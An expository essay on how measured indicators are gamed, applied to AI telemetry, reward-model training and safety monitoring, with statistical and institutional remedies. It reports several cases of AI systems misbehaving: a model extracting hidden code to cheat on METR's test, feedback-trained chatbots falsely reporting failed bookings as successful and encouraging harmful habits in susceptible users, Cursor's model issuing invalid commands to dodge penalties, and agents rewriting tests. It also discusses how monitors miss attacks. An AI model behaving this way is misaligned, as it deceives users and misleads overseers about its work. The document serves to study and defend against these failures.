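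Meanwhile, human review failed to keep up. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. As a result, the number of requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

Contrary to what the multitask model would suggest, reviewers wrote as many careful reviews as before while they chased the target. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. The need for careful review tripled, however, and the count of merged requests did not show that this uncounted work had failed to keep up. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Slower damage, such as code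 that nobody understands, could take years to appear.

A second study found signs of less thorough code review at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. For changes with no trace of AI, the share that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of change. A company that tracked only the share reviewed would have missed this decline in its human-written code. The decline does not prove that reviewers took less care, because it could partly reflect wordier code that needs less discussion per line.

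### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the index was meant to help the public follow the pace of AI development. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL3 AI collaborates under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

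Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other work records, and had its own models do the rating. It acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work. An earlier attempt surveyed staff. Anthropic cited that survey in a risk report, but METR (2026) reviewed it and judged it to be little evidence of the overall risk. The survey's faults included a small sample and questions that people find hard to answer accurately. Using work records avoids faulty self-assessment, but the result now depends on how a model distinguishes collaborating from leading.

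The line between AL3 and AL4 matters because so much of the work lies just below it. Over 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above and 26% was rated as led by Claude, so about 64% was rated AL3. If the raters wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4, the true share that Claude led would be about 19%. A constant error rate could not easily produce the rise from under 1% to 26% unless AL3 work was rare in February. A change in the rating model between the two months would be a more serious problem, because a newer model might rate the same messages differently.

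The records themselves could add to the trend. An agent leaves a written record of nearly everything it does, while two researchers who solve a problem over lunch may leave none. As agents take on more work, the records could overstate their share of it.

Anthropic has reasons to want both a high figure, which would impress customers, and a low one, which would alarm fewer regulators. The stakes are modest while the index is only for information. If governments or companies agreed to slow down when the index passed some level, staff would have a reason to describe their work differently, and the models that rate the work would read those descriptions.

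### How to count a model's cheating

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different answers to one question. METR estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. During this test the model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way, and the estimate depends on what one does with those attempts:

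| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the cheating attempts as failures probably understates what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

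The recording rule alone changed the figure by a factor of more than 20. METR had no stake in whether the figure was high or low, although OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the published account. METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

This was a test before release, not telemetry, but the same question arises whenever a developer counts deployed agents' successful sessions. If a customer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent rewrites the tests, the log may well show a completed task and a thumbs-up from a customer who has not yet checked the work. A test laboratory knows the right answer and can search for cheating, whereas someone counting millions of customer sessions usually has only the transcript and the customer's reaction.

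## Experiments with AI models trained on a measured signal

Training a model on customers' reactions can distort the indicator in a way that has no close parallel in an office. At the complaints desk, somebody had to decide to record a complaint as an "enquiry". In training, an algorithm makes many small adjustments to the model, each in the direction that raises its score. The result can be misleading even if nobody intended that or knew it was possible.

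### A stand-in for the true goal

Researchers need to know the true quality of answers to see measured quality diverge from it, and paying people to judge every answer is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used automatic scorers instead. A large "gold" scorer stood in for true quality. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller scorers learned to imitate its choices. The researchers then used a small scorer as the indicator, optimizing a language model's answers to score well on it. They also tracked the gold score, which had no influence on the optimization.

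The simplest way to push is *best-of-n*, which means drawing *n* answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest measured score. As *n* grows, the kept answers drift away from what the model normally writes. *KL divergence* measures this drift. It is the average, over the kept answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues call its square root *d* and found that the gold score follows

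R = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how fast the indicator's faults reduce that gain. In an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.1, true quality peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and returns to its starting level of 0 at *d* = 10. The measured score keeps rising. In the experiments it rose roughly in proportion to *d*, so the table sets the score equal to *d*.

| Distance (d) | Answers to choose from (n) | Measured score | True quality |
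|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 150 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | over 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

Drawing 200 billion answers to one question is impractical. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve on up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. Their indicators were faulty enough that true quality rose and then fell within that range. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model because each adjustment builds on the last. Its curve, R = d(α − β log d), also turns down eventually.

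Independent, normally distributed error in the indicator would not produce the fall, though heavy-tailed error could. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the scorer applying what it learned from ordinary answers to answers unlike them. For example, longer answers may well be better among the ordinary ones, but the scorer keeps rewarding length even when the model's answers have become so long that nobody wants them.

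Larger scorers had a smaller β, and scorers trained on more comparisons also performed better. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall in true quality occurs with some newer methods that have no separate scorer and adjust the model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with another model's verdicts used as a proxy for true quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

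Retraining the scorer on fresh feedback should slow the damage, with diminishing returns. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new scorer for each, adds βd log k to true quality, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.7βd. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

The main revision concerns where the peak lies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a much larger gold scorer. They prove, for normally distributed quality, that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

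√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence, or d². Once *K* passes log *M*, moving further from the starting model gains nothing more and risks making the answers worse. More data therefore moves the safe limit outwards, but very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

This fits the experimental results well, though a plain log *M* fits about equally well for the smallest scorers. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking the best of many random draws using noisy evidence. Head office does the same when it copies its top-scoring branch.

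Because the gold scorer is itself a model, these experiments measure how far an indicator departs from the judgements it learned from, but not how far people's judgements depart from what is good for them.

### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked at that further gap. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and put it in four settings:

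- a user tempted by a harmful habit confides in a chatbot therapist;
- an assistant tries to book a ticket and meets an error that the user cannot see;
- a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time;
- a user asks about politics.

Other models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings levelled off.

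Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had gone through. Users sincerely rated it well because they had no way of knowing otherwise until they reached the airport.

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habit. It learned to encourage those users while still giving the others proper advice. Averages conceal a problem this rare, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of the affected users. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. More generally, training a model against a monitor's output can make the monitor less informative.

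The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. The 2% result depends less on realism because it needs only a few people who reward bad advice, but the chatbot must be able to recognise them. In the experiment, it had a short description of each user's character, and real conversations may offer weaker clues.

### Real users

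Meta has run the closest thing to a controlled experiment with the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give a reply a heart. Users do this for about one reply in 1,000. Hearts seemed a sensible indicator because new users who gave them more often were more likely to be active in their second week.

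The researchers then trained three versions of a larger model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

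People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data replies with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Training on hearts therefore rewarded goodbyes. The model said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn to a user who had not finished. Users did leave more hearts, as the scorer had predicted, but a heart became a less reliable sign that the conversation had gone well.

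The smaller gain is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may account for many hearts. The larger gain is much too big to be due to chance.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Of the eight versions released to the public, all but version 12 increased users' engagement in week-long trials. In 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from real users, the team's learned scorer rated version 12's replies above the previous version's. That was well above the usual 50–65%, yet the measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed below that threshold and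 did better, which is encouraging, but the evidence is only one failure and three successes. Engagement is also only an indicator, since people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off.

Nie and colleagues also tried scorers that predict a thumbs-up and judged them unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments are common, so such a scorer would favour flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update. Meta used these scorers only to help rank candidate replies for its training examples. This pushes the model less strongly towards earning a thumbs-up, though the top-ranked replies still shape it.

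Flattery alone is weak evidence that feedback caused it, because a model may flatter before anyone has rated it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces flattery through every saved stage of fully open models and attributes it mainly to the earlier stages, in which a model learns from general text and example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier results conflict on whether models already flatter at the general-text stage. Han and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because anything their three versions had learned earlier was the same in all three.

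Training on telemetry can be much faster than Meta's release cycle. The company behind the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two faults caused by the recording rule in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model could avoid a bad mark on a difficult task by issuing one, and it began to do so. The company then counted these examples as failures, much as the Kenyan charity gave absent pupils a low mark. The model also put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Staff noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

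Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to hide from real users, who complain when their work does not get done. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The argument holds for code that visibly fails to run, but not for cases like the travellers with imaginary tickets. A company can also report only the faults it has found.

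A ratio can also improve mostly because its denominator shrinks. Cursor reports that a new version of its autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). They benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore, though the 28% figure could be misread as meaning that they accepted more.

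Users' feedback can still be useful for training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on people's natural replies to a model, and *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports better recommendations. The first study used a fixed set of conversations, so it cannot show what would happen over many rounds of release and retraining.

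### Training on a signal and selecting on it

These experiments apply far more pressure to a model than most operational figures do. Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples per step, so the score could influence the model over a million times. A count of incidents or refusals often affects a model only when managers use it to choose between a few finished versions.

The same score can give very different results when used to evaluate models than when used to train them. Before training anything on predicted hearts, Han and colleagues applied their scorer to ten earlier model versions that had not been trained on it. The average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when those versions went live. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. The researchers suggest using the score, alongside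 other checks, to block bad releases.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 forum post, illustrates the difference with a search for a French speaker. If you ask strangers to translate a phrase until one of them can, you will probably find a French speaker. If you instead put up a poster promising a fortune to whoever first asks for it in French, the next passer-by will look up the words. Asking strangers only selects among people as they are, while the poster gives everyone a way to pass without knowing any French.

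Gao and colleagues' measure of distance gives a rough idea of how much weaker selection is. Choosing the best of ten versions corresponds to a *d* of about 1.2, which is well short of the peak in the invented case above. At that distance, true quality is 1.05 and measured quality is 1.2. The values of α and β would be different for versions of a model than for answers to a question, but a single choice among ten can exploit only the faults that one of the ten already has.

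Selection still fails if none of the candidate models is sound, and a weak test barely improves the odds of picking a sound one. The forum post acknowledges that if 1% of models are sound and sound ones are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being sound.

The effects of small choices also accumulate. Suppose a company picks the best of ten versions every month and builds the next ten from the winner. If each month's changes are independent of the last, the divergences add, and after a year *d* is about 4.1, which is more than a single choice among 60,000 versions would produce. Engineers will also notice which versions win and build more like them, so they start to do what the training algorithm does.

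The two uses also overlap in practice. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about the French speaker, points out that an ordinary training objective already contains many rough proxies for good behaviour. The signals developers leave out of training determine what they can still measure, which is a reason to leave some out. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings and then relied partly on the same kind of rating to approve the release.

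## Statistical remedies

A signal kept out of training or a bonus scheme is useful only if someone collects it. It is best to start with the cases that the main indicator leaves out.

### Sampling the cases that nobody counted

A count of flagged sessions doesn't show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. Reviewers can estimate this by reading a random sample of the sessions it did not flag. Inspectors of English crime records do something similar when they start from calls to the police rather than from recorded crimes. Repeat readings were also among the reforms that reduced false passes in Gujarat.

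A hypothetical AI developer has 1,000,000 sessions in a quarter. Its monitor flags 2,000, and reviewers confirm that 1,000 of those were harmful. The reviewers also read a random 20,000 of the unflagged sessions and find four more harmful ones. Each sampled session represents about 50 unflagged sessions, so the monitor probably missed about 200 harmful ones. The next quarter, an engineer raises the monitor's threshold.

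| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions confirmed among those flagged | 1,000 | 600 |
| Harmful sessions found in 20,000 unflagged ones | 4 | 12 |
| Estimated number missed (95% interval) | 200 (54 to 511) | 600 (310 to 1,050) |
| Estimated total | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Share that the monitor caught | 83% | 50% |

The headline count falls by 40%, but the estimated total stays the same. The samples are too small to rule out a change, since the true total could have risen or fallen by about 400. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many reviews.

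A random sample of unflagged sessions may contain no harmful ones even when some exist. If a share *p* of unflagged sessions is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. This gives the *rule of three*: after reviewing *n* sessions and finding none harmful, reviewers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To bound the rate of missed sessions at 1 in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 and find none. People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts a week, and at that pace 30,000 would take more than 11 years.

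Reviewers can save some work by sampling more heavily where they expect misses. Suppose 150 of the 200 missed sessions are among 50,000 that scored just below the threshold. Splitting the 20,000 reviews evenly between that group and the rest reduces the standard error of the estimate from 100 to about 74. The other 50 missed sessions, scattered among 948,000, account for most of the remaining error.

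Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when harm is rare. If they wrongly judge one harmless session in 10,000 to be harmful, they will add two false cases to the sample and 100 to the estimate. A second reader can catch these by rereading the few sessions judged harmful. Overlooked harm is harder to correct. If reviewers recognise only three-quarters of harmful sessions, an estimate of 200 should be 267, and finding the missing cases would mean rereading the whole sample. The developer can instead add sessions already known to be harmful and count how many the reviewers recognise. This works only if the added sessions are as hard to recognise as the harmful ones already in the sample. Reviewers who judge one session at a time will still miss an attack spread over 20 sessions, so part of the sample should consist of whole accounts.

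Privacy is a harder problem. Nearly all of the 20,000 users in the sample did nothing to warrant scrutiny, and some will have written about an illness or a divorce. Sampling only people who consent would protect users' privacy, but attackers are unlikely to agree. The developer could have another AI model read the sample first and pass on only suspicious sessions, though a model that resembles the monitor may miss the same sessions the monitor missed. Business customers that keep their conversations from the developer would have to draw and review the sample themselves, or let an outsider do it.

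### Independent measures and how they decay

Household surveys can check police records only if people answer them, and the Crime Survey for England and Wales has had trouble getting people to answer. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the people who stop answering resemble those who continue. Suppose that 5% of households suffer a burglary each year and that 70% of households answer the survey, whether or not they have been burgled. The survey correctly finds 5%. Some years later, only 40% of the other households answer, while 50% of burgled households still do because they have something to report. The survey now finds 6.2%, a rise of almost a quarter, although the burglary rate hasn't changed. A bigger sample would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't correct this bias.

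Such a change could contribute to the unexplained divergence between the survey and the police figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation has recommended that the national statistics office work with the police inspectorate to find the causes.

American researchers have usually looked for inflated scores on a state's high-stakes school test by comparing them with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, on which little depends for schools. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) lists the weaknesses of this comparison. The national test covers only three school grades, and not every year. It uses a different scale, and pupils who know it has no consequences may not try. Lack of effort distorts comparisons of trends less than comparisons of levels, but trends can still mislead if effort changes over time.

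People also disagree about what an independent measure has to show. A panel convened by the national test's governing board concluded in 2001 that any growth on it should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differ in format and difficulty. A state whose own scores rose by ten points could pass this check with a national gain of half a point. Koretz and Béguin object that question format is usually irrelevant to what a score is supposed to mean, so a gain that disappears when the format changes is a reason to doubt the score. Their objection is convincing for format but weaker where the tests cover different material. It would help to agree before the results arrive on how large a gap will count as a warning.

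An indicator that agreed with an independent measure before stakes were attached to it needs to be checked again afterwards. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), a handbook chapter on school accountability, endorses earlier work showing that validity evidence from low-stakes tests cannot justify using those tests for accountability. Meta's score for predicted hearts has the same limit, because its accuracy on models that had not trained on it did not guarantee that it would be accurate on models that had.

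For AI telemetry, surveys suit common outcomes better than rare ones. At a rate of 1,200 harmful sessions per million, a survey of 5,000 sessions would include about six harmful ones. A developer could learn much more about whether people got a useful answer, particularly by asking them a week later, when they knew whether the code worked or the ticket existed. If managers then rewarded staff for the survey results, staff would have a reason to influence who answered.

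### Audit questions inside the test

Koretz and Béguin propose a *self-monitoring assessment*, a high-stakes test with the check built in. They argue that scores become inflated because tests repeat in predictable ways. Questions about Pythagoras's theorem on a Massachusetts test generally needed whole-number answers, so a coaching book advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who memorises these can get the marks without being able to solve any other right-angled triangle.

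One way to describe a test is to compare two weights for each skill. The *test weight* is how much a small improvement in that skill changes the score (the partial derivative of the score). The *inference weight* is how much the skill matters to the conclusions people draw from the score. Teachers can inflate scores by moving lessons away from topics that matter but rarely come up, or by coaching pupils in details that matter only in the exam.

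An *audit item* is a question that avoids the test's usual pattern. It might cover a topic the test normally omits, or present a familiar topic in an unfamiliar way. Suppose that over three years the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 75% on the ordinary questions and from 55% to 58% on the audit items. Twelve of the 15 points did not carry over to the audit items, which suggests that scores on the ordinary questions are inflated.

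A real analysis is harder because a point gained on easy questions is not equivalent to a point gained on difficult ones. Test-makers put everything on one scale by repeating some *linking questions* from year to year. If more pupils answer these correctly, the calculation treats the pupils as more able. But coaching can make the linking questions easier too, and the calculation then counts the coaching as ability. Audit items that first appear in the third year have no trustworthy scale to join. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that deal with this in different ways:

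| When the audit items appear | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| From the start, the same ones each year | Puts all questions on one scale before coaching begins | Test-makers don't yet know what teachers will coach, and teachers may come to recognise the items |
| From the start, in sets that rotate | The same scale, with less risk that teachers coach the audit items | Needs a large and varied stock of questions |
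| After a few years | Test-makers can study the coaching books first | Can compare schools but not measure the total inflation so far |
| From the start, with more added later | The early items connect the later ones to the original scale | Takes up space in the test, and fails if teachers coach the early items |
| After a few years, with a trial on pupils elsewhere | Provides a common scale without early audit items | The other schools gain little, and their pupils may not try |

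Some evidence supports the idea. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of an American graduate admissions test in which questions that copied both the mathematics and the style of earlier ones were easier than questions that copied only the mathematics. In Kentucky, researchers compared new questions with reused ones. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were relatively harder, though only modestly, for schools whose scores had risen most. The researchers found no such pattern in reading.

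*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials of purpose-built audit items, which used mathematics tests in which earlier research had found inflation. In many cases the audit items worked as expected. The gap between pupils' performance on ordinary questions and on audit items was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had just missed the pass mark the year before, both of which earlier research had linked to test preparation. A number of results were null, but the trials were biased against finding inflation, and a null result might also mean that an audit item was poorly designed or that the method lacked power. Koretz and Béguin also suggested that audit items would discourage coaching, but the trials tested only whether the items detect it.

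Audit items are also politically difficult, because schools, districts and state officials all want scores to rise, and in the short run the items can only leave reported gains unchanged or reduce them.

An AI developer could use audit items to check a monitor. Engineers would write attacks that pursue familiar aims in unfamiliar ways and send them through the live system. Suppose that over a year the monitor's detection rate rises from 80% to 95% on familiar attacks but stays at 60% on the reworded ones. Most of the apparent progress would then be in recognising known wording. Engineers will want to train the monitor on the attacks it missed, and if they do, they will need new audit items.

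### Rotation and chance

If people coach for whatever is predictable, making questions less predictable should reduce coaching. Koretz and Béguin think it impractical to do this for a whole test, because it would take too many new questions and make one year's results hard to compare with the next. Rotating a few audit sets reduces both problems.

Chance can also protect work that would otherwise go uncounted. In the small multitask model of the complaints desk, stakes of 1 on the hinge lead the worker to spend three hours a day on it and none on calls to elderly customers. Suppose instead that her bonus depends on one of the two tasks, and that the manager tosses a coin *after* the work is done to decide which. An hour on either task now earns her half the bonus on average, so she solves

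2a + b = 4.5 and a + 2b = 4.5

and spends 1.5 hours on each. She works as long as before but still makes the calls. If both tasks are worth 1 to the company and she doesn't mind risk, the combined benefit to her and the company is 3.75. With the best stakes that the manager could announce for the hinge alone, it is 3.25.

This randomisation works only if the worker can't find out the result of the toss early. The company must also be able to measure the calls when the coin picks them, so randomisation does not help with work that nobody can measure. A worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay if her bonus depends on a coin toss. Frankel and Kartik point to a fuller analysis by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) of how random rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort.

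Deciding by coin toss which of two tasks to assess largely meets the usual objection that people need to know what they will be judged on, because the worker knows both tasks and the standard for each. Teachers likewise can know the whole curriculum without seeing the exam. Secret criteria are much harder to defend. A worker who doesn't know that phone calls count towards her assessment has no reason to make them, and she can't challenge a mistake in a rule she has never seen. European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) note in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Secret criteria also leak unevenly, so a branch manager who lunches with head office may learn them first and be able to game them before others can.

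An AI developer could tell users exactly what it forbids without saying which sessions its reviewers will sample. It could also keep several monitors that play no part in training and draw one at random for each quarter's audit, so that engineers cannot tune a model to satisfy it. All the monitors would first have to score the same set of sessions. Otherwise, a change in the quarterly figure might reflect only the choice of monitor.

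### Giving a manipulable figure less weight

Managers can choose a rule that gives people less reason to game it, rather than hiding the rule. Frankel and Kartik work out how much less weight to give a score when the weight affects the score.

Suppose head office wants each branch's budget to match its quality θ, but sees only a score. It sets the budget at *w* times the score, plus a constant that keeps the average right. The weight now acts as the stakes, so in Frankel and Kartik's linear model without noise the score is θ + wk, where *k* is again gaming ability. If θ and *k* are independent and both have variance 1, the average squared error in the budgets is

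(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the loss from giving too little attention to real differences in quality. The second is the loss from rewarding gaming, which grows quickly as the weight rises because a higher weight both encourages gaming and increases the reward for it.

| Weight on the score | How head office arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the scores | 1 |
| 0.59 | Allows in advance for how branches will react | 0.29 |
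| 0.68 | Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 1 | Uses data from before the scores affected budgets | 1 |

Estimating from the old data gives the scores a weight of 1, which is no better than ignoring them. If head office then re-estimates from the gamed data, it gets 0.5. Branches game less at that weight, so the next estimate rises to 0.8. The one after that is 0.61, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.68. Fixing the weight at 0.59 instead would reduce the error that remains at 0.68 by about 9%.

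In this example, re-estimating the weight under the new conditions provides most of the benefit, and lowering it further adds a little. When quality and gaming ability are independent, the best weight is never more than about 21% below the one that re-estimation reaches. The benefit can be much larger if the worst branches are the best at gaming.

Keeping the weight low takes discipline, because at 0.59 branches game the indicator so little that a new analysis of the data would support raising the weight to 0.74. A manager who follows each new analysis will end up at 0.68. Competition makes restraint harder, because a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to rivals that used them fully. Frankel and Kartik expect the same among colleges that use admission tests.

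The advice to give a gamed indicator less weight does not always hold. If gaming ability is valuable, as when skill at preparing for exams helps a student at college, a higher weight may reveal more of what the college wants to know. A higher weight may also be right if people raise the score through effort that does some good. If every branch inflates its score by the same amount, head office can subtract that amount and has no reason to reduce the weight.

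Björkegren and colleagues tested a related method with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their app mimicked lenders who set credit limits from people's phone use. To find out which habits were easy to fake, they paid randomly chosen participants to change particular ones. People found it easier to change how often they contacted others than how often others contacted them, and they changed texts more than calls. Simple figures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complicated ones, such as how much the length varied.

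The researchers used these costs to build rules that anticipated manipulation. They then offered people money if the app classified them as, for example, high earners based on their phone use. The new rules classified people more accurately than standard ones. When participants learned how the rules worked, the standard rules lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while the new rules lost only about 8%. Secrecy therefore protected the standard rules, but weights that anticipated manipulation provided much of the same protection. The rewards were modest, at up to 1,000 shillings. A lender would also have to repeat the work whenever someone found an easier way to fake a habit.

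In some cases a decision-maker can tolerate gaming and compensate by raising the threshold for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma consider an AI agent that reports how likely an action is to succeed, gets permission if the figure is high enough, and is also scored for accuracy. Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 70% chance of success, the penalty for misreporting is the square of the exaggeration, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent. An agent whose true figure is 0.7 can then exaggerate by up to 0.2 without losing out, since 0.2² = 0.04. If the overseer approves only reports of 0.9 or more, every agent at 0.7 or above will find it worthwhile to meet the threshold, and no agent below 0.7 will.

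This result is so far theoretical, and it depends on the overseer knowing what approval is worth to the agent. If that value varied between agents in ways the overseer could not see, a single threshold would no longer separate them correctly, and the problem would be closer to Frankel and Kartik's. Accuracy scores also require known outcomes, and nobody finds out whether a refused action would have succeeded.

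In Meta's experiment with hearts, the smaller training weight reduced helpfulness less, but users also left fewer extra hearts. This result does not test Frankel and Kartik's formula, because the formula assumes a linear response, which a model in training may not follow. Their broader advice still applies to a developer's safety indicators, so a release decision should give less weight to a count of flags, which an engineer can change with one setting, than to an estimate from a random sample.

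### Publishing breaks in a series

None of these remedies will help a reader who unknowingly compares figures recorded under different rules. The simplest precaution is to mark on the chart where the rule changed. Applying both rules to the same period is better still. If the old rule gives 1,000 incidents in one quarter and the new rule gives 600, readers can multiply later figures by 1,000/600. A count of 660 the following year would correspond to about 1,100 under the old rule, a rise of 10%.

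The conversion is reliable only while the mix of cases stays similar. If the new rule leaves out mild incidents and those become more common, the converted figure will be too low. Data from one overlapping quarter also don't measure how staff will behave once they have learned the new rule.

Many changes in recording have no single date. English police forces improved their recording gradually after 2014, each in its own way, so a chart cannot mark the change at one point. The Office for Statistics Regulation has asked the national statistics office to publish what improvements the forces made, how they check their data, and the strengths and limits of their computer systems. Readers would then know which trends to doubt, although the series itself would remain uncorrected.

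AI developers are better placed than the police to correct a series, because they can apply a new rule to old data. If the monitor's scores are still on file, engineers can apply this quarter's threshold to last quarter's sessions in an afternoon. In the invented example above, the new threshold would have produced about 600 confirmed cases in the first quarter as well, and the 40% fall would disappear. A change of monitor is harder to correct for, because the new one has to be run on the old transcripts, which the developer may have deleted to protect users' privacy. Keeping a small random sample of each quarter's transcripts, with users' consent or with personal details removed, would make later comparisons possible.

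Managers can also misuse a marked break. A manager who expects a bad quarter might change the definition of an incident just beforehand, and the chart would then accurately show a new series with no earlier figures for comparison. Publishing the old series alongside the new one for a year would make this less tempting.

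## Institutional remedies

Marking a break in a series lets readers see that somebody changed a rule, but it doesn't remove the motive for changing it. An organisation can assign the recording to people who don't gain from the result, protect those who record bad news, or reduce the consequences attached to the number.

### Separating recording from judgement

The simplest form of separation is to have the recording done by people whose own performance the figures do not measure. At the complaints desk, a clerk from another department could listen to the calls and decide which were complaints. Some English police forces did something similar when they moved crime recording to central units. Washington's old Staff Review Unit had more authority. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, a coordinator in the unit, who had to know both city and federal criminal law, had the final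 say when officers and sergeants disagreed with the unit about an offence.

The best evidence for separation comes from the Gujarat audits, where central payment and outside checks sharply cut false passes. The police evidence is weaker because the English forces that centralised their recording made other changes at the same time.

A central unit can itself give staff a new reason to distort records. Washington's police plan to track common errors and the staff who make them most often. This will show who needs training, but an officer who fears being identified may record whichever offence is least likely to be sent back for correction.

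A stronger form of separation lets statisticians use what people tell them but forbids anyone to use it against the person who supplied it. The United Nations' principles for official statistics require agencies to keep data about individuals confidential and to use them only for statistics. In the United States, an employee of a statistical agency who wilfully discloses such data can face five years in prison. A tenant can therefore tell the census about a lodger her lease forbids without worrying that her landlord will find out.

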